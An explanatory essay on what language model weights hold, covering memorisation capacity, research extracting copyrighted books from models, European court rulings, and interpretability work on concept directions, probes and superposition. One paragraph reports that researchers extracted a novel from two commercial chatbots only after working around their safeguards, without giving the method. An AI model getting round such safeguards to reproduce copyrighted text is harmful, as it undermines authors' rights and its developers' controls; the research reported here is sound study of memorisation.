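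### How much a model can memorise

A model can produce a text without having memorised it. It may correctly answer an addition problem it has never seen, or repeat "cat" many times because a user asked it to. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that the text takes fewer bits to store when the model is available. They calculate the number of bits from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, as in arithmetic coding. They count only the bits saved beyond what a reference model would save, where the reference model represents general knowledge of the language.

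Researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, to find the most that a model can memorise. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so using its predictions to encode the string saves no bits. Once the model has memorised the string, it gives each correct token a probability close to 1, which saves nearly all 704.

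Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the savings. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,700 strings. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per weight. These models stored each weight in 16 bits. Doubling that to 32 raised the average ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits did not increase memorisation.

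At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 60 terabytes of text, about 1,900 times as much as the model could memorise. Morris and colleagues put the same number of tokens at about 7 terabytes, which is still 220 times as much. Even if general knowledge of the language compressed the 60 terabytes to a tenth of their size, the result would be 190 times as much as the model could memorise.

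This calculation applies the figure to a model 3,500 times larger than any on which Morris and colleagues measured it. They also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, but used it to test how well one can tell whether a given text was in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, with the lower figure from a study of invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random data and found only about 0.8 bits. For 70 billion weights, these estimates range from 7 to 35 gigabytes, and even the highest is too small to hold the whole training text.

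Morris and colleagues also trained models on passages of web text, with duplicates removed. Once a set of passages exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between them, which produces general patterns. With the largest sets, models given the first 32 tokens of a training passage completed it no more often than they completed passages they had never seen, so the successful completions came from the text being predictable, not from memorisation.

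### Which books researchers have recovered

The training text of a commercial model contains duplicates, and an average over all of it can hide a book that the model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 14 models whose weights anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

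Cooper and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of each of the 50 tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

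By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives results for stricter standards and for two other models. Each figure is the share of the book in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

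| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

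Most of the 200 books had results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. The models reproduced almost nothing from the play *M. Butterfly* or from Graham Greene's *The Third Man* except the copyright notice. Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 0.6% over random passages from Books3. Some books were in between. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's model of similar size and 6% for Alibaba's.

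In these tests, the model received 50 correct tokens for every 50 it had to produce, so a high figure doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book. Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter*. Given only the chapter numbers and "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first sentence, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

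Companies that keep their weights private add safeguards to their chatbots, but these don't always prevent the recovery of training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of these companies' models by asking them to continue a book from a short phrase near its start, and then to keep going. With *Harry Potter*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the first request directly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers worked around their safeguards. Recovery didn't succeed in every case.

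Cooper and colleagues checked whether the models in these studies could have produced the passages by chance, or because the prose was predictable. They used four books that came out in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above 10^-15. By Morris and colleagues' measure, each of the novel's other passages would take about 50 bits or more to store with the model's help, while a memorised passage takes at most 10.

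Phi 4 provided a second check because Microsoft didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could reproduce from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

### How a model can memorise whole books but little of its training text

A book is very small compared with a model. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 0.27 megabytes. The estimated capacity of 31.5 gigabytes could hold more than 100,000 books of that length, even uncompressed, if it held nothing else. A model without room for 99.9% of its training text can therefore still have plenty of room for *Harry Potter*.

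Which texts a model memorises depends partly on how often they appear in its training data. Each repetition of a passage pushes the weights the same way, so a passage that appears thousands of times has a much larger effect than one that appears once among trillions of other tokens. Passages from popular books appear across the web in quotations, reviews and pirated copies. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote.

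Repetition doesn't fully explain how much of a text a model memorises. Models of similar size that had almost certainly all seen *Harry Potter* memorised very different amounts of it. Newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues say that researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

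A failure to recover a text also doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. The researchers recovered about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B using 50-token prompts from the book, and nearly 80% using 800-token prompts. For other books, recovery levelled off well below 100% as the prompts got longer, and for the new novel it stayed at zero.

### Is recoverable text in the weights?

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT would output hundreds of words of a *Times* article when given its beginning. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that text that comes out of a model must already be in its weights because "There is nowhere else it could be" (quoted in Cooper and colleagues).

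When a model generates page 200 of a novel from six tokens of page 1, the text must come from the weights. Neither the prompt nor the program contains page 200, and the tests on new books show that chance can't account for the model generating it.

Critics reply that weights contain only statistical relationships. Wyczik (2025) points out in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that no single weight corresponds to a work, and that memorised text results from many weights interacting with the model's general language abilities. Okoń (2025) reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international legal scholars nevertheless treat memorisation as a form of copying. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, disagree because nobody can identify a specific work within the weights.

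Dupont and colleagues stored photographs as small networks, with each photograph spread over many weights. So the fact that a work is spread over many weights doesn't determine whether the weights contain a copy of it.

Wyczik also suggests that models lack the capacity to store entire works. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could memorise 450 megabytes, far less than its training text. But 450 megabytes is over 1,600 times the length of *The Great Gatsby*. By this estimate, a model can't store most of the works it was trained on, but it may still store any particular one.

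A better objection is that a model's output also depends on the prompt. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the mere possibility of an output doesn't show that the model contains it. With a long enough prompt, a user can also supply the very words that the model then repeats. Whether a model contains a text therefore depends on how likely it is to produce the text and how much of it the prompt has to provide. Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole *Harry Potter* book from a prompt that provided almost none of it, but needed long stretches of *Beloved* to continue that book. A user might need a thousand tries to get a passage with a probability of 0.1%, and couldn't tell which attempt was right without already having the book.

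The same file can therefore contain a copy of one book, fragments of another and nothing recoverable of a third. Cooper and colleagues conclude that both sides in the copyright disputes oversimplify. Authors have called models giant copying machines, while companies have said that models contain only statistical correlations.

### What courts have decided

If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, everyone who offers the weights for download is distributing that book. Courts can order infringing copies destroyed, as they have with pirated DVDs. Judges in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about whether weights are copies, though on different evidence.

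The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 in a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the case covered GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models because the models could reproduce them, regardless of how memorisation works technically. In its view, both the weights and the chatbot's answers were unlawful reproductions. The European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying to analyse large collections of text, did not cover this.

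The ruling relied on the same inference as Cooper and Grimmelmann, but some of the evidence was weak. Wyczik mentions a chorus of 25 words, and Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI memory is fragile garbage lasts forever* describes a fragment of 15. A fragment that short is much weaker evidence of a stored work than a novel, particularly if its words are common and repetitive. Open Future wants courts to set a minimum length. Wyczik asks for tests of whether the output is repeatable, how long it is and how probable it is under the model, similar to those Cooper and colleagues ran.

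In 2026 the same court extended its reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, over six works. Conventus Law reports that Suno denied storing anything, arguing that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. This capacity argument has the same gap as before, because the weights could still hold six songs, which are far less than 1% of a large music collection. Suno also blamed the user, because GEMA had entered the full lyrics in its 338 prompts. GEMA answered that the lyrics affected only the stress of the syllables, not the music. If so, the tunes had to come from the model, but the words in the output were not evidence of storage, because GEMA had supplied them.

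The court largely agreed with GEMA. It held that a model memorises a work when its weights keep more of it than patterns and correlations. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The comparison fits a memorised song, but not the model as a whole. The deadline for an appeal had not passed when The Freelance reported the ruling in September 2026.

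The English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* in the same month as the first Munich case. Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because its weights did not "store or reproduce" them.

This conflicts with the Munich rulings less directly than it seems to, although The Freelance describes it as a direct contradiction. Getty argued that copying during training made the resulting model an infringing copy, whether or not any picture remained in it. It had not argued that the weights stored copies of its photographs. The court therefore didn't have to weigh evidence that particular photographs had been recovered, as the Munich court did with lyrics and songs. An image generator may also memorise different amounts than a language model does,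 so the finding about Stable Diffusion is weak evidence of whether Llama contains *Harry Potter*. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026.

The European Union's highest court is hearing its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises the court on how to decide. He discusses whether training involves reproducing protected works, including in a part headed "The trained model in itself", but says that some of his views on such matters are provisional. He advises the court not to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The judges have yet to decide, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can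 infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

The case also shows why a chatbot's answer can be poor evidence about its weights. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while it prepares an answer, and the fetched text becomes part of the prompt. If it repeats a fetched article, the words come from the prompt and needn't be in the weights. In this case, Gemini's summary also included a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Tests like those by Cooper and colleagues rule out fetched text by running the model without web access and controlling every token of the prompt.

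American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. They have generally rejected the claim that a model infringes just because it learned from protected works. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find a copy only where it is easy to extract the work from the model, a likely outcome they call unsatisfying as policy. Both worked on the tests of the 200 books, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits.

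Such a rule would match the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot with safeguards, such as a filter on its answers that can make a book more difficult to extract. If someone released the same weights for download, users could run them without the filter and might extract the book easily.

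## What would show that weights encode an abstract concept?

An abstract concept stays the same while the words change. For example, "She isn't here", "nobody came" and the French "il ne vient pas" have no word in common, but all three express negation. Royalty and "the opposite of" are also abstract concepts. A concept can also apply across media, as when a photograph of a crown and the word "queen" both relate to royalty.

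A remembered string, by contrast, is a particular sequence of tokens. Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter*, but reciting requires only the right next token each time, which a model could produce without any concept of a wizard. Similarly, a model that outputs "A queen is a female monarch" may just be repeating a sentence from its training data.

Researchers have four main ways to test for a concept. They can try to decode it by predicting from the activations alone whether a text involves it. They can change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. They can check whether these results hold for wordings or languages they didn't use to find the concept. They can also repeat the tests on an untrained network of the same design, where the tests should fail.

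*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and inserting the pattern in the wrong place must be able to mislead the model. Researchers can test these conditions by decoding the activations and changing them. But a pattern that stands for "this is page 1 of *Harry Potter*" could meet all three, so distinguishing an abstract concept from a remembered string requires testing the pattern on new wordings or other languages.

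### Words as directions

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from the input layer of a language model. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". The example became famous through word2vec, a program from the same year that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it.

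Suppose each word has only two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| woman | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| king | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| queen | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Subtracting "man" from "king" gives (−0.1, 0.7), which is roughly a step towards royalty. Adding this to "woman" gives (−1.1, 0.8), which is 0.22 from "queen" and 0.71 from "woman", the next nearest word.

The same step from "man" to "king" can also measure how royal a word is. Multiplying it by a word's vector, number by number, and adding up the products gives 0.47 for "king" and 0.72 for "queen", but −0.03 for "man" and 0.17 for "woman". Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single one stands for royalty. The step changes many of them at once. A direction like this is called a concept direction because the numbers vary along it with one concept.

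Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the pattern by how often words appear together. They treat each word as a list of attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, and assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently. Under this assumption, if "beard" appears five times as often near "king" as near "queen", it also appears five times as often near "man" as near "woman". When word vectors are fitted to the logarithms of these frequencies, equal ratios become equal differences, so the step from "queen" to "king" matches the step from "woman" to "man".

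The analogy still holds if researchers first delete the data on how often paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", appear near each other. So the relation comes from how each word is used with many others.

However, the "queen" example makes the method look better than it is. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) reports that the word nearest to the result is almost always one of the input words, such as "king", unless researchers exclude them. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) adds that vectors can score well on the standard test just by placing "Paris" near "France", whether or not the step from "France" to "Paris" matches the step from "China" to "Beijing". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early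 test but under 30% in a larger one.

### Is every concept a direction?

Word vectors are weights, like the rows of an embedding matrix. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks also represent concepts as directions in their activations. Lee and colleagues found 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022.

The claim that networks represent concepts as directions has a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers.

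A direction suits a concept that comes in degrees, but not one that runs in a cycle. If the days of the week lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The months also formed a circle. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay a little further towards Tuesday than "Monday" did.

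A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the day of the week. Engels and colleagues still consider the circle linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat plane. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition. They also report that in two models the mapping from a country to its capital was linear, while the mapping from a company to its chief executive was not. Linear mappings tended to appear for pairs that often occurred together in the training data.

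Even so, directions may be enough to represent a very large number of concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of concepts a network can store as directions can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The evidence is consistent with many concepts being directions and some having other shapes.

### When a probe does the work itself

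To decode a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes an activation and predicts something about the text. For negation, they could train it on activations from sentences labeled as negated or not, then test it on new sentences. A linear probe can only detect directions, as in the royalty calculation above, while probes with hidden neurons can detect more complicated patterns.

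Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, such as word classes and sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of such information shows. For example, activations usually preserve which word was in the text, so a large probe can learn for itself which words are nouns, even if the model doesn't separate nouns from verbs.

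Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 labels. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and trained the same kinds of probe on those. The random labels follow no pattern in English, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

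A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% right on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have done almost as well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the large probe and 26 for the linear one. Shrinking the large probe's hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

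These control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language because they give "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on the random labels when they read a network with random weights, so accuracy on those labels depends on the network as well as the probe.

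Researchers can also design a control for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to distinguish internal states that led to success from those that led to failure. Because the probes could have scored well by detecting only a state's position in the sequence, the researchers also trained control probes on data with the outcomes shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

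A probe can also fail because researchers are looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%.

### Changing the activations

A model may not use the information that a probe finds. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, about as many as guessing would. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29.

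To see whether Mistral and Llama used the circle, the researchers changed the activations at the day's token. They moved the point on the circle to the position of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the models' scores towards the answer for the new day almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. The researchers could predict which day's answer the scores should move towards, so this is much better evidence than a change in the output alone, which almost any serious damage to the activations would cause.

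It is harder to show that a model doesn't use a concept, or that it needs one particular direction. If researchers remove one direction and nothing changes, the model may be using the same information from elsewhere. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation for this reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs it.

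### Concepts shared across languages

The weekday circle might depend on seven English words. Translation is a stricter test, because "skirt", the Estonian "seelik" and the French "jupe" are different strings with the same meaning.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ran such a test on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained mainly on European languages. In their main example, the model translates "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, and the researchers average its activations at the end of the word it is translating. They then ask it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but from one layer onward they replace the activations at that word with the average. The model answers "moulin", the French for "mill".

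Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average. The planted activations therefore carried the meaning "mill" in a form that the model could turn into French, while the rest of the prompt still determined the language of the answer. This should have failed if the model had a separate concept of a mill for each language.

Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 pairs of nouns and many combinations of languages. For most combinations, the model produced the planted word at least as accurately as in normal translation. Part of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over several languages mostly leaves the meaning their words share. The method worked less well for rare words, and the study covered only nouns and single-word translations.

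*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found similar evidence by comparing the concepts active in English sentences with those active in their Mandarin translations. In multilingual Llama and Qwen models, a sentence had more in common with its translation than with a random Mandarin sentence. In GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, there was almost no difference. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) cites studies that found grammatical concepts and some internal mechanisms shared across languages.

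Concepts aren't completely shared across languages, though. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. Learning a second language changed these positions more than retraining an English-only model from a different random starting point did. So a model can use related concepts in several languages while its concept of a wedding dress still depends on which languages it has learned.

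### What an untrained network can do

Some apparent concepts come from the text and the network's design, so they would be there without any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few concept directions. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals.

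A language model wrote a description of what each direction responded to. Each description was scored by whether a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the direction. In many settings, especially with larger models, directions from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

This can happen because a random network still receives ordinary text. Even with random numbers in the embedding matrix, "France" always enters the network as the same vector. The layers scramble that vector, but they use the same fixed numbers each time, so later activations can still show that the token was "France". A direction can therefore be accurately described as "responds to the word France" even though the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

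So a large collection of directions with sensible descriptions doesn't by itself show that a model has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues don't claim that trained models lack concepts. They found that directions in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one token or a few. The random networks were very poor at predicting text, so they gave no correct answers about weekdays that researchers could shift.

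### From activations to weights

Apart from the arithmetic with word vectors, all these tests examine activations. To draw a conclusion about the weights, researchers can use the comparison described earlier for "Paris", changing only the weights and keeping the program and prompt the same. If a concept appears with one set of weights and not with another, the difference must come from the weights.

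Several of these experiments compared how networks with different weights processed the same or similar text. Heap and colleagues ran trained and random networks on the same kind of text, and the more abstract directions appeared only in the trained ones. Körner and colleagues gave the same translation prompts to 26 versions of EuroLLM saved at different points in training. The shared concepts appeared early and became more precise as training continued. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the same English words in models with different weights and found them in different positions.

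The order of the week has to come from the weights, because the prompt "Two days from Monday is" names only one day and doesn't indicate that Wednesday comes two days later or that Sunday is next to Monday. The prompt is still necessary, because with the weights fixed, changing it from weekdays to gardening makes the weekday concept disappear from the activations. The weights therefore carry a disposition to form the concept when given a suitable text.

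This argument doesn't show where in the weights the disposition lies or what form it takes. Different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. In the six-weight network described earlier, doubling the four weights in W1 and halving the two in W2 changes every number in the file. For the input (3, 1), the hidden neurons give 4 and 8 instead of 2 and 4, but the output is still 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 10. The outputs for all other inputs stay the same too.

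Similarly, a direction that stands for red in one language model may stand for nothing in particular in a separately trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore had to rotate one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common words before they could compare the two. For the same reason, no one can find "royalty" in one model by searching for the numbers that represent it in another.

For a single word, part of the concept may be in its embedding row, as with "king" in word2vec. Negation depends on how words combine, so the layers must help produce it. The models Mukherjee and colleagues trained differed more in their activations than in their embeddings, and most in the middle layers. This suggests that much of the effect of a second language comes from the layers' weights, but there are millions of them.

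Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* points out that finding a pattern for Paris doesn't explain how the model builds that pattern from simpler parts. Researchers can edit weights to see which ones affect a concept, but those weights may also affect many other concepts. The disposition to use a concept could lie in one identifiable part, such as a neuron, or in many parts that the model also uses for other things.

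## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

The simplest way for weights to encode concepts would be for each neuron to stand for one concept. People could then read a model by listing what each neuron responds to. Each concept would also correspond to particular numbers in the file, the weights of its neuron. In GPT-3, a neuron has 12,288 input weights, which determine what activates it, and 12,288 output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream.

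### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer seemed to have a clear meaning.

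The neurons of language models looked no better. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. One is from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of the AI company Anthropic. A rater scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

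The other result comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used one language model to describe the neurons of another. The describing model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "words about ships". A model then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description is scored by how close the predictions are to the real activations. By its most generous measure, the project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. A low score can mean that a neuron has no single function, or that the describing model failed to identify it.

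### Three concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) explored the idea in networks small enough to study completely.

Suppose a network has to represent opera, tractors and chess in only two dimensions. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for opera, (−0.5, 0.87) for tractors and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess. The network represents a text by adding up the directions of the concepts in it. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the total and that concept's direction, multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products, and then applies ReLU. The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5.

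| Concepts in the text | Total | Opera reading | Tractor reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opera and tractors | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a text about opera alone, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the two negative ones, so the readings are exactly right. In a text about opera and tractors, each concept lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. In a text about all three concepts, the directions cancel out, so the network can't distinguish it from a text about none of them.

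The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. The network could instead give opera and tractors one dimension each and always read chess as 0. Suppose each concept independently appears in a text with probability p, and the error is the sum of squared differences between the readings and the correct values. Ignoring chess then gives an average error of p. Sharing the two dimensions gives 1.5p² + 1.5p³, because errors arise only when at least two concepts appear.

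If each concept appears in 1% of texts, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015, which is 66 times smaller than the 0.01 from ignoring chess. If each appears in half of all texts, sharing gives a slightly larger error than ignoring chess, 0.56 compared with 0.5. Anthropic's small networks learned to share dimensions when the concepts were rare, and the directions formed regular geometric shapes.

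If the two dimensions are two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for opera and −0.5 for both tractors and chess. This grouping is arbitrary, since the network could have swapped opera and chess with the same result. A researcher who knew that a neuron responds to opera could then infer almost nothing about what else it responds to. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to look for concept directions instead.

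Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose the same two neurons represent only opera, as (0.71, 0.71), and tractors, as (0.71, −0.71). The dot product of these directions is 0, so the network can read both concepts correctly even when they occur together. It has as many dimensions as concepts and no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case as one of three. The other two involve concepts that aren't directions, and representations that combine simpler parts.

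### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced superposition with an example from InceptionV1. The essay argues that Cammarata and the other researchers misread their main examples.

They had relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. According to 高's (2026) Chinese summary of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, InceptionV1's training pictures included many animals, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that its images would activate a neuron more like real photographs do. They also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most.

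With these changes, neuron 4e:55 turned out to respond to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, as do cat faces and car fronts. Round shapes, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. Almost any two things have something in common, so a shared property of cats and cars is weak evidence by itself. Flames and water jets are better evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars wouldn't expect them to activate it.

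The example in *Zoom In* was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, thought the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Cammarata, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and their signal continues to both the car and the dog classifiers. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and doesn't know of any published one.

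These corrections concern only a few neurons, so Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, where almost no neurons had seemed interpretable, 99% to 100% were interpretable after retraining. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

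*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) notes two more of the essay's findings. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons still seemed interpretable. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find concepts hidden by superposition, mostly found copies of existing neurons.

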